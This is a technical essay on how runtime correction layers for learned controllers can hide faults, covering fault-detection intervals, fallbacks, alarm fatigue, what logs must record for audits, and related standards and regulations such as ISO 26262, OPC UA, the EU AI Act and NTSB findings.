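ISO 26262, which covers faults in the electrical and electronic systems of production road vehicles, uses "latent fault" more narrowly than defined earlier. In Microchip's summary, a latent fault causes harm only in combination with other faults, and within a set interval no safety mechanism detects it and the driver does not perceive it. A controller fault that a filter silently corrects fits this description. If the filter detects the fault in time and a dashboard light warns the driver, the fault is no longer latent, even though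 the filter is still correcting its effects.

The standard also has a latent fault metric, which Texas Instruments describes as the percentage coverage for detecting or preventing latent faults. Suppose hardware faults that are harmless on their own occur 100 times per billion hours in a system, and 15 of those would stay hidden. The metric is then 85 percent, below the 90 percent target for the strictest of the standard's four safety levels.

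The metric counts random hardware failures, which have a measurable rate. A mistake a neural network learned in training is a different kind of fault, because every copy of the network has it from the first day. A filter could hide such a mistake for years without changing the metric.

The 2018 second edition of ISO 26262 is still current, though ISO has marked it for revision. *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2025), a set of slides from the engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA, expected the third edition at the end of 2027. *Automotive Standards Update* (2026), a blog post from the training company Omnex, gives the second quarter of 2028. It also lists the validation of machine learning and runtime assurance among the gaps the committees still have to address.

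Standards for AI components are newer and less settled:

- ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, covers AI in vehicles and includes examples of architectural measures. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue sooner than a full standard.
- ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, applies beyond cars. It describes methods, including the use of conventional safety functions to protect equipment that AI controls, which is what most correction layers do. As a technical report, it sets no requirements.
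- The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is meant to supply requirements on the same subject. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, an entry in the German standards institute's catalogue, lists Part 1, the requirements, as a project. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, contains examples and was a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026.

### What a time limit on detection requires

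A designer can use an acceptable accident rate to work out how long a fault can be allowed to last. In the example above, a limit of one accident per 10 million hours allows each controller fault to last about 10 hours, including repair time.

A system that corrects its own outputs also has to report faults and distinguish them from normal operation. An oven that warms up every morning triggers its output clamp each time, so the clamp's activation alone is a poor indicator of a fault.

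The limit also has to cover detections that are slower than average. The delays given earlier for the cumulative-sum monitor, for example, were averages, so some detections took longer. ISO's vocabulary notes that a test may also have to find the same fault more than once before the system reacts, which adds delay.

The layer itself needs testing too. Many chips test themselves when they start. Wu (2017) quotes a condition from the safety documentation in *Definition of multiple-point fault detection interval*, a question on a chip maker's forum: a restart may no longer count as a measure against latent faults if the time between restarts is longer than the detection interval. An oven that runs for months therefore needs a test during operation. For example, the software could pass a dummy command of 140 percent through the clamp every hour, without sending the result to the heater, and check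 that the clamp corrects and reports it.

Some faults have no effect until a particular situation arises. If an oven's controller goes wrong only during warm-up and the oven starts cold once a week, monitoring the controller's outputs may take a week to reveal the fault. Finding the fault within a 10-hour limit would require feeding recorded warm-up data to a copy of the controller.

### Practical rules and their weaknesses

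The right time limit on a substituted value depends on the state of the machine. With the heater held at full power, the oven reaches 210 degrees in 15 seconds from 150, but in only 5 from 190. A fixed limit of 10 seconds is therefore safe from 150 degrees but not from 190. A limit that varies with temperature needs a reliable temperature reading, which the system may have lost. When the time runs out, the system should move to a safer response. On Qantas Flight 72, the computers instead accepted the next value unchecked.

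A cap on interventions triggers a stronger response when the layer acts too often. In the earlier example, a slightly worn heater raised the average from 46 interventions per 1,000 steps to 73. A cap of 66 per 1,000 steps would flag the worn heater in about 78 percent of 1,000-step periods. If the steps are independent and last a second each, it would also flag a healthy oven about once every nine days. That rate of false alarms may be acceptable if the response is a message to a technician, but not if it is an aircraft's forced landing.

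A cap also doesn't account for the size of each correction, and it works poorly for controllers that constantly rely on their filter. Reaching the cap should never turn off correction, because the machine would then receive the kind of commands the filter had been correcting.

Latching means the backup controller keeps control until a separate release condition is met, even if the danger has passed. Hobbs and colleagues list release conditions such as a fixed time, a particular configuration of the machine and a decision by a human operator. The F-16 system latches only until the aircraft is on a collision-free course. Other systems stay latched until a supervised computer reset.

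In the 2026 journal version of their paper, Nesti and colleagues use a stricter threshold for returning control to the neural network than for taking it away. Their monitor calculates an instability index for a pendulum, which is 0 at balance and 1 at the edge of the region from which the backup controller is sure to be able to recover. The backup takes over at 1 and gives control back at 0.1. The gap between the thresholds prevents rapid switching, but a faulty network still regains control every time the pendulum is steady.

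A latch that lasts until inspection solves that problem, but one stray bit flip can then stop a machine for a day. The latch can also lock out a working part, as when Airbus's early design rejected the one correct sensor on a test flight. One compromise is to let the machine resume after a brief fault but keep the fault record open until a technician closes it. The machine then has to check that record whenever it restarts, which the sensor unit on Malaysia Airlines Flight 124 did not do.

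Graded fallbacks arrange the responses in order. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, define four steps for a robot whose safety check has rejected every candidate action:

1. Stop, using a braking manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance.
2. Reverse to the last state in which an acceptable action existed.
3. Search again with more candidates and a shorter planning horizon.
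4. Ask a person to take over remotely, and save the observations for analysis.

According to the paper, the robot tries the steps in order until one succeeds, and the first step, stopping, is always available. Taken literally, this means the robot would never reach the later steps, so they presumably serve to get it moving again. This order suits a machine that can brake safely in every operating state, which an aeroplane cannot do.

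Each extra step adds transitions for engineers to test, and a step that the robot rarely uses can have a fault that nobody notices. A ladder can also hide a decline, because a robot that stops and recovers 50 times a day may still finish its work. Zhong and colleagues therefore want researchers to report both a robot's collision rate and how often it uses its fallbacks. They point out that a robot is not useful if it is safe only because it constantly stops.

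### Alarms that nobody heeds

A report is useful only if somebody acts on it, and false alarms lead people to ignore reports. If a real fault occurs once per 1,000 hours, the cumulative-sum monitor with a threshold of 12 gives the operator more than 600 false alarms for each real one. With a threshold of 20, it gives about 11.

Occasional neglect can undo most of the benefit of prompt repair. In the accident example, suppose staff repair nine out of ten controller faults within an hour but dismiss the alarm for the tenth, and that fault lasts 1,000 hours. The average fault then lasts about 100 hours, and the accident rate is about 90 times higher than if they had repaired every fault within an hour.

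People may also turn the protection off. During the development of the F-16 system, one pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn it off. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the developers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and this order was critical to the system's acceptance. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers used the results to define an acceptable recovery as one that begins with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. Waiting that long avoids annoying pilots, but leaves little room for error in the terrain map or the aircraft's estimated position.

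Designers can accept many more false alarms with lift doors. A person the system misses could be hurt, while a false alarm does little harm because people can usually take the stairs.

Sending every report to the same person makes overload worse. An operator needs an alarm only for something that requires immediate action. A report that a heater has lost a fifth of its effectiveness can go to the maintenance staff instead, as one message with a repair deadline. Without a deadline, the message may have no effect, as happened on the Malaysia Airlines aircraft.

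### Do safety and visibility conflict?

A system can correct a fault and still report it. *ISO 26262 Fault Analysis in Safety Mechanisms* describes an error-correcting circuit for computer memory that can both correct a single wrong bit and signal the error. One of the circuit's inputs turns off this correction but leaves the reporting on, so the two functions are separate. The F-16 system likewise has to tell the pilot when a recovery begins and ends, and record data about each one. An oven's clamp could reduce a 140 percent heater command to 100 percent and report the original value in the same step.

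Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail obviously is therefore compatible with keeping the oven at 200 degrees, provided the warning is obvious.

Repairing the fault still conflicts with keeping the machine in service. In the accident example, if a manager leaves a faulty controller running until the end of an eight-hour shift, the chance that the filter fails before then is about 8 in 100,000. Over 1,000 hours, it is about 1 in 100. Finishing the shift might be reasonable with a drying oven but might not be with a driverless bus. A report lets the manager or operator make that choice, but it also gives them a reason to postpone the repair, since the machine still works.

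Designers can press users to make a repair by deliberately reducing performance until the fault is fixed. An oven that warms up at half its normal speed is hard to ignore. However, making a fault visible this way takes away capacity that the machine may need. Limiting a car's power prompts the driver to visit a garage sooner, but the car also takes longer to clear a junction.

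## What must be recorded so that corrections can be audited?

An auditor reviewing a correction weeks later needs to know what the model proposed, what the actuator received, which rule changed the output, what information that rule used, and who learned of the correction. A warning light can alert an operator at the time, but it leaves no record for the auditor.

The most damaging omission is the raw output. Suppose a computer fault corrupts one output to 600 in the oven with a target of 200 degrees, a clamp from 0 to 100 percent and no rate limit.

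| Time | Reading | Raw output | Executed command | Rule applied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12:00:00 | 200 | 60% | 60% | None |
| 12:00:01 | 200 | 600% | 100% | Clamp, upper limit 100 |
| 12:00:02 | 204 | 44% | 44% | None |

A log that records only times and executed commands would contain the commands 60, 100 and 44, which are all permitted and look like a brief call for heat. Recording the temperature too helps, because the controller normally sends 60 at 200 degrees, so full power there is odd. But the temperature can't show whether the controller proposed 100, 140 or 600.

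If the log also contains the network's inputs, the auditor can run the same network on them again. If the network gives 600 again, it learned a bad response, and every copy of it has the same defect. If it gives 60, something corrupted the value during or after the calculation. The replay needs the exact version of the network, all its inputs, and its internal state if it has memory. Graphics processors can round slightly differently from one run to the next, so a tiny discrepancy does not indicate a fault.

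### What each record should contain

| Auditor's question | What to store |
| --- | --- |
| What did the model propose? | The raw output, before any limit |
| What did the actuator receive? | The executed command and, if a sensor measures it, what the actuator did |
| Which rule changed the command? | Each rule that acted, the limit in force and the value after each rule |
| What information did the rule use? | The readings and state estimate, with times of measurement and quality flags |
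| Which software was running? | Versions of the model, the correction layer and their settings |
| Who learned of the correction? | Whether an alarm went off, where it appeared, and who acknowledged it and when |

The logger has to read the raw output before the first limit. In networks with a saturating output, and in the controllers by Zhao and colleagues, that limit is inside the network.

If several rules act in turn, the log must record the value after each one. If a rate limit of 5 points a second follows the clamp, the clamp cuts the corrupted 600 to 100, and the rate limit then cuts it to 65. A log that records only the last rule would show a rate limit cutting 100 to 65, which also happens in normal operation whenever the oven needs heat quickly.

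Recording the limit in force matters most when the limit changes during operation, as the barrier filter's does with temperature. The filter by Huriot and colleagues adjusts its own criterion, so an auditor could not find that criterion in a settings file.

The storage format can also hide a bad value. If the logger stores the raw output as a single unsigned byte, which holds only 0 to 255, then 600 wraps around to 88, an ordinary heater command. JSON, a common text format for logs, cannot represent NaN, so some programs write an empty value instead. The auditor then cannot tell whether the output was NaN or missing.

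The components' clocks must also agree. If the thermometer's clock is 2 seconds behind, the thermometer logs the 12:00:02 reading of 204 as 12:00:00, and the oven appears to have overheated before the bad command. Synchronising the clocks prevents this, as does a step number that every component copies into its records.

Logging the raw output at both the controller and the correction layer helps locate faults. For example, if the controller logs 60 and the correction layer logs 600, the value was corrupted between them, and the network doesn't need to be retrained.

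An auditor needs to know which people a message could have reached, so a single field for "alarm raised" is not enough. On the Malaysia Airlines aircraft, for example, the maintenance message never reached the crew.

### How much storage does this take?

A record of 200 bytes has room for 25 numbers at 8 bytes each. At 100 records a second, a day takes

100 × 200 × 86,400 = 1,728,000,000 bytes

or about 1.7 gigabytes. A one-terabyte drive would hold more than a year and a half of these records. The oven, with one record a second, needs only 17 megabytes a day.

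Uncompressed video from a camera with 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, 3 bytes per pixel and 30 images a second takes up about 16 terabytes a day, over 9,000 times as much as the command log. Compressing the video to 8 megabits a second reduces this to 86 gigabytes, still 50 times the size of the command log. Compression also discards fine detail that the network may have responded to, so a replay from compressed video might not reproduce its output.

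Designers can therefore store every command but usually have to choose which images to keep. Sending the commands elsewhere costs more than storing them on the machine, since 1,000 machines would transmit 1.7 terabytes a day. A fleet operator might keep the full records on each machine and transmit a daily summary.

### Recording only around an event

Many recorders save storage by holding the last few seconds of data in temporary memory and copying them to permanent storage only when a trigger occurs, such as a crash or an alarm. They lose everything recorded earlier.

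Suppose a thermometer's reading drifts by 0.01 degrees per second, and an alarm sounds when it differs from a second thermometer's by 5 degrees. By then the drift has lasted 500 seconds. A recorder that keeps only the last 30 seconds would show the difference growing from 4.7 to 5 degrees, but not when the drift began.

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) shows how much can go unrecorded even with several recorders. In February and March 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars hit stationary vehicles on freeways in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. Both cars were using BlueCruise, Ford's system for hands-free steering and speed control under the driver's supervision. The investigators reported on inattentive and impaired drivers, the limits of the cars' collision avoidance and the lack of data. They did not attribute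 either crash to a corrected command.

| Recorder | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BlueCruise module | Nothing from the crash | Last 2 seconds, with very low-resolution images |
| Driver-monitoring module | Last 5 seconds | Last 5 seconds |
| Continuous transmission of BlueCruise data | Part of the trip, ending 5 minutes 30 seconds before the crash | No part of the trip |
| Transmitted record of driver alerts | Alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash | Alert 26 seconds before the crash |
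| Standard event data recorder | Required vehicle data, nothing on BlueCruise | Required vehicle data, nothing on BlueCruise |

At about 72 miles per hour, the Philadelphia car covered its last 65 metres in 2 seconds. Moments earlier, another car ahead of the Ford had swerved around the stopped vehicles. The short recording limited what investigators could establish about that car's movement and how it might have affected the Ford's view of the obstacle.

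Investigators could not determine why the San Antonio module's recording failed. Ford suggested that the module had suddenly lost power before it could store its data, but police photographs and video showed the car's hazard lights flashing after the crash. A recorder that writes data continuously depends less on what happens after the impact.

A recorder triggered only by a crash saves nothing when a correction works, because there is no crash. It would therefore miss the successful corrections, which are the ones that can hide a fault.

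The designer could trigger recording at each intervention, but this barely reduces the amount of data if the filter acts on most steps. It also leaves out the steps without an intervention, which contain most of the evidence of a slow fault. Recording commands continuously and saving images only when triggered avoids both problems. A few images taken at random times would also show what normal operation looks like.

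### Marking substituted values in industrial data

OPC UA, a standard for exchanging data between industrial machines and software, already provides a way to label values that are not ordinary measurements. It attaches a 32-bit status code to each value. According to OPC Foundation's *StatusCode*, the first two bits classify the value as good, uncertain or bad, and further bits give the reason. Programs must check the code before they use the value. OPC Foundation's *Data Access status codes* adds codes specific to device data.

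| Code | Meaning | Heater example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good_Clamped | The server accepted a written value but clamped it | A program writes 140 and the server stores 100 |
| Good_LocalOverride | Someone has overridden the value, typically by disconnecting the input and forcing a number | A technician forces 60 percent during a repair |
| Uncertain_SubstituteValue | Someone has manually overwritten an operational value | An operator types in 200 for a broken thermometer |
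| Uncertain_NoCommunicationLastUsable | The link has failed, and this is the last good value | The data link freezes at 150 |
| Uncertain_SubNormal | Fewer sources are good than the calculation requires | Two of three thermometers have failed |

Clamped and overridden values both count as good, so a program that checks only the first two bits of the status code would treat them as normal. The code for a substitute value describes a manual change, so it doesn't quite fit a value that software substitutes automatically.

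The time at which a held value was last known to be correct is also lost when a link fails, because the server's timestamp then shows when the server last checked the link. The standard expressly rules out using another code, Uncertain_LastUsableValue, to mark stale data, despite its name, and leaves programs to detect staleness from timestamps.

The standard also has bits for historical data that distinguish raw, calculated and interpolated values. An archive that receives only the clamped heater command of 100 can correctly mark that value as "raw", even though it is not the controller's output before clamping.

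OPC UA servers may not define their own status codes, so a designer can't add one for "changed by the barrier filter". The original command and the name of the rule that changed it need separate variables. OPC UA can carry these, but the status codes don't require a designer to provide them. The current release of the device-data part, OPC Foundation's *OPC Unified Architecture* (2026), is from April 2026.

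### What openpilot keeps

openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program from the company comma.ai, logs requested and applied commands separately. Its code for Mazda cars takes the requested steering and limits it according to the previous command and the torque that the driver applies to the wheel. It then writes the result into a copy of the request, leaving the original unchanged. The request goes into a message called CarControl and the applied command into one called CarOutput. The logs can also contain the network's outputs and the messages that openpilot sends to the car.

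An auditor can calculate the size of each correction from the requested and applied commands, but has to work out the reason for it. If the request was 0.8 and the applied command was 0.5, the driver may have been turning the wheel the other way, or the request may have risen too quickly. To find out which, the auditor would have to rerun the limiting function with the recorded driver torque, the previous command and the limits in that version of the code. The program also applies zero steering whenever automatic steering is inactive, so a difference does not always mean that a limit changed the command.

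Conventional software turns the network's output into the steering request, so a fault in that software would look like a fault in the network to someone who began with CarControl.

The software version matters especially for a program that anyone can modify. Castillo (2026), in *NHTSA Investigates Comma AI Openpilot After Fatal Crashes*, reports that NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened a preliminary investigation on 21 September 2026 into five crashes of cars with comma devices. The regulator also wants to know whether the drivers were running modified versions of openpilot. It has not established what caused the crashes.

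### When corrected values become training data

Engineers often use logs from one controller to train the next or to fit a model of the plant. If a log records corrected values as sensor measurements or as the controller's original outputs, those errors carry over to the new controller or model.

Suppose the oven warms at full power from 110 to 190 degrees in 20 seconds, and the data link freezes halfway, at 150. The correction layer holds 150 until the link recovers at 190, and the log stores the held values as measurements. The readings rise by 4 degrees in each of the first ten seconds, stay flat for nine and then jump by 40. Data-cleaning software may discard the jump as an outlier, leaving 19 steps with an average rise of 40/19, or about 2.1 degrees a second. That is the rate expected from a heater that has lost about a fifth of its effectiveness. A model fitted to these data would treat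 that loss as normal, even though the heater has no fault.

Storing only the raw command causes a different error. In the three-row log, the oven's temperature does not change at 60 percent power and rises by 4 degrees after the raw output of 600. A line through those two points gives 4/540, or about 0.007 degrees per point of power. The true figure is 0.1, because the heater received 100, not 600. A filter built on this model would predict that an extra 40 points of power raises the temperature by 0.3 degrees instead of 4, and could let the oven overheat.

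Logging only executed commands can also make a safeguard less reliable. If an engineer used the oven's executed commands to set the permitted range of a runtime guard like Wang's, the data would include an apparently normal example of full power at 200 degrees, which was actually the result of the corrupted output.

Corrected values can still be useful for training. For the drying-oven controller that always outputs 95 percent, the executed commands are better examples than the raw ones because they contain the filter's safe limits. An engineer might deliberately train a new network to imitate them. The choice between raw and executed commands also depends on the learning algorithm, as the docking and pendulum tests showed. The engineer therefore needs both columns, with a label on every substituted value, so that each training method can use the right one. Software should write a corrected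 reading into a new column and never overwrite the original.

The label also has to stay with the value when the data is copied. If a program exports the held 150 to a spreadsheet without its status code, the value will look like an ordinary measurement. If engineers record which logs went into each training set, they can later find the models trained on such values.

### Protecting the log

A hash function turns a record into a short fingerprint, and even a small change to the record produces a different fingerprint. In a hash chain, each fingerprint also depends on the one before:

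H_n = hash(record_n, H_(n−1))

If somebody changes 600 to 100 in an old record, the fingerprints of that record and all later ones no longer match. A person with full control of the archive could recalculate the whole chain, so the operator should regularly send the latest fingerprint to an outside party, such as once a day. A typical fingerprint takes 32 bytes, so adding one to each record raises the daily total from 1.7 to 2.0 gigabytes.

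The chain can show that nobody has altered a record since the logger wrote it, but not that the record was correct. If the logger wraps 600 around to 88, the chain is still intact but the recorded value is wrong. This is another reason for the controller and the correction layer to keep separate records.

An auditor must be able to detect missing records. Numbering records consecutively makes gaps visible, and OPC UA has an overflow bit that indicates when a full queue has discarded some changes. If logging would delay a command to the actuator, the logger should discard records instead and count how many it discards.

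### Who can read it?

Even an intact log is of little use if investigators can't retrieve it. In the BlueCruise investigations, the NTSB needed Ford's help to retrieve the data, and Ford needed a special tool from the supplier of the driver-monitoring system. Without that help and that tool, neither the investigators nor the police could have determined whether BlueCruise was on.

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks afterwards, from an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when the investigators contacted it. A NHTSA order requires manufacturers to report certain crashes if driver assistance was on within the 30 seconds before the crash, but they can report only crashes they know about. Ford's data transmissions did not include airbag activation.

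Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents, about 85 percent of the total, and Ford reported 35. Nine manufacturers reported fewer than ten each. Tesla listed transmitted vehicle data as the source for 83 percent of its incidents. The NTSB concluded that the database probably misses many crashes, and thought that differences in the driver-assistance systems were unlikely to explain the whole gap between manufacturers. Uneven recording can also distort counts of interventions, since a manufacturer that records them thoroughly can look worse than one that doesn't.

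Even a complete report may be unavailable to the public. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes from October 2025 that the news site Electrek matched to reports Tesla had filed with NHTSA. In each, a Model 3 had stopped in a live freeway lane, another vehicle hit it, and the Tesla's driver died. According to the reports, a driver-assistance system was engaged. Tesla withheld as business secrets its account of what happened, which software the car was running, and whether the system was approved for use on that road.

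TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* points out that the redactions make it impossible to tell which of Tesla's two driver-assistance products was in use. It also notes that the system might have stopped the cars because the drivers fell asleep or had a medical emergency. Nobody has publicly established why the cars stopped, and neither article offers evidence that a correction layer played a part.

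Only the public versions of the reports are redacted, so NHTSA can still use the full ones. But outside researchers cannot check whether the two cars ran the same software, or compare them with other cars running the same software. Popa also reports that the Dutch vehicle regulator approved Tesla's supervised self-driving system in April 2026 and sealed its safety review at Tesla's request.

Manufacturers have some good reasons to keep records secret. A competitor with enough pairs of inputs and raw outputs could train a copy of the network, and camera recordings can identify passers-by. These reasons support giving regulators and accident investigators fuller access than the public, but they are much weaker grounds for withholding a software version number.

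### What the EU AI Act requires

None of the rules described below explicitly requires a record of what a learned controller proposed before a correction layer changed it. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to imposing a general duty to keep logs, which it applies to high-risk systems. These include AI used as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity, and AI safety components in certain products that need an outside safety assessment. After a postponement in 2026, the duty starts on 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second.

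Five articles bear on an audit:

- Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks, to monitoring by the provider and to monitoring by the organisation that uses the system, called the deployer.
- Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for an appropriate period of at least six months, unless other law says otherwise.
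- Article 26 requires the deployer to monitor the system, to keep the logs under its own control for at least six months, and to alert the provider and the authorities to risks and serious incidents.
- Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use.
- Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days. The limit is 10 days after a death and 2 days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

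Article 12 of the EU AI Act arguably covers a correction from 600 percent to 100, because the event is relevant to identifying a risk. But the provider could log the event without the original value, or decide that a routine clamp is not relevant. The Act lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification systems.

Articles 72 and 73 also allow corrections to mask faults. Under Article 72, a provider could collect data on how well the controller and the filter perform together and never examine the controller separately. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, which the Act defines as involving actual harm such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of infrastructure. A fault that a correction layer handles successfully causes no such harm, so the provider need not report it.

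Six months is short for a slow or hidden fault. The failed accelerometer on the Malaysia Airlines aircraft stayed in place for more than four years. For the heater that wears evenly over 400 days, a six-month log examined on the last day would begin with the power already at about 77 percent. It would not include the healthy value of 60 percent. A provider can keep logs for longer than the minimum, and a permanent daily average would take almost no space.

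Cars and aircraft fall outside these five articles, because the Act leaves them to the EU's separate approval laws for vehicles and aviation.

### Standards that are still drafts

Two standards are meant to set out the technical details of the logging duty, and ISO/IEC 24970 is the international one. Its draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), was open for voting from 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the standard had reached the final-draft stage but was not finished. StandICT.eu's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, also lists it as a final draft and describes its contents as common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, for use with a risk management system.

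The draft European standard, prEN 18229-1, refers to the international one. According to VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging*, the draft distinguishes changes inside an AI system, such as in sensor values or performance, from changes outside it, such as in its users or environment. It also covers how to implement logging and how to use risk management to decide which events to log. The draft went out for comment on 28 May 2026, and publication is planned for 30 May 2027, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*. Publication on that date would leave providers about six months before the first group's duties begin.

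Neither StandICT.eu's summary nor VDE's list of topics mentions values before correction. If risk management determines which events are logged, a provider that has not identified fault masking as a risk may have no reason to log the raw output.

### Recorders in road vehicles

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires a data storage system for automated driving. The system records and timestamps events such as switching automated driving on or off, asking the driver to take over, starting an emergency manoeuvre and detecting a severe failure. These records can show whether the car or the driver was in control, but not whether the car carried out a different steering angle from the one the software proposed.

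Separate rules cover event data recorders, which capture the moments around a crash. The NTSB writes that since July 2022 new car models in the EU must record the state and activation of all safety and accident-avoidance systems for the 30 seconds before the event that triggers the recording. By July 2024 the requirement covered all new passenger cars. These records could show an auditor that automatic braking was active, but not what an earlier stage of the software had requested.

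US rules do not require cars to record any data on partial automation. In 2024, NHTSA extended the required pre-crash recording from 5 seconds to 20 and raised the rate from 2 samples a second to 10. It had also planned to seek comments on requiring automation data, but dropped that plan in 2025.

The NTSB had asked for such data since investigating a fatal 2016 crash in Williston, Florida. In 2017 it called for data on the "frequency and duration of control actions" by automated systems. In March 2026 it closed those recommendations because it found the response unacceptable, and it replaced them with new ones. In letters sent in April, the NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require a record of at least the system's availability, successful and rejected attempts to engage it, alerts the driver received, and any faults that occurred.

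The new list is more specific, so it is easier to turn into a regulation. It is also narrower in one respect, because it no longer mentions control actions. A fault that a correction layer handles might appear under system faults, but only if the layer reports it as a fault.

Ford told CNN it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration", Skores reports in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*. The company also noted that the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise.

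### A flight-recorder rule on filtered signals

The closest legal precedent for keeping the original value comes from aviation. In November 2001, American Airlines Flight 587 crashed after taking off from New York. The aircraft's systems had filtered the rudder signal before it reached the flight recorder, and investigators spent a lot of time and money trying to work out how the rudder had moved.

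A US Federal Aviation Administration rule (Federal Register, 2010) prohibits airlines from filtering certain signals before recording them, unless they can show that they can accurately reconstruct the originals. The agency proposed a stricter ban in 2006, but relaxed it after concluding that the filtering on Flight 587 was a problem only because it could not be undone.

Airbus and Boeing objected to the cost of modifying many aircraft systems, and the agency shortened the list. The final rule covers the positions of control surfaces and the positions and forces of the pilots' controls, including the throttle lever. It leaves out slowly changing measurements that filtering barely affects, as well as heading and engine thrust. For those two, the regulations already required recording the values shown to the crew, which the display smooths. An auditor of a learned controller may likewise need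 to know both what the operator saw and what the sensor measured.

The rule concerns measurements and pilots' inputs, and says nothing about the proposals of a learned controller. Its test of reconstruction is still useful for deciding which corrections need a separate record of the original. Suppose a smoothing filter stores 80 percent of its previous value plus 20 percent of the new signal x:

y_next = 0.8 × y + 0.2 × x

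Anyone who knows the formula can reverse it:

x = (y_next − 0.8 × y) / 0.2

If the stored value goes from 60 to 62, the original signal was (62 − 0.8 × 60) / 0.2, or 70. Rounding limits the accuracy, because an error of 0.5 in each stored value can become an error of 4.5 in the calculated signal.

A clamp has no such inverse, because raw outputs of 100, 140 and 600 all become 100. A hold or a switch to a backup controller discards the raw output. These corrections can pass the reconstruction test only if the raw output is stored before the layer changes it.
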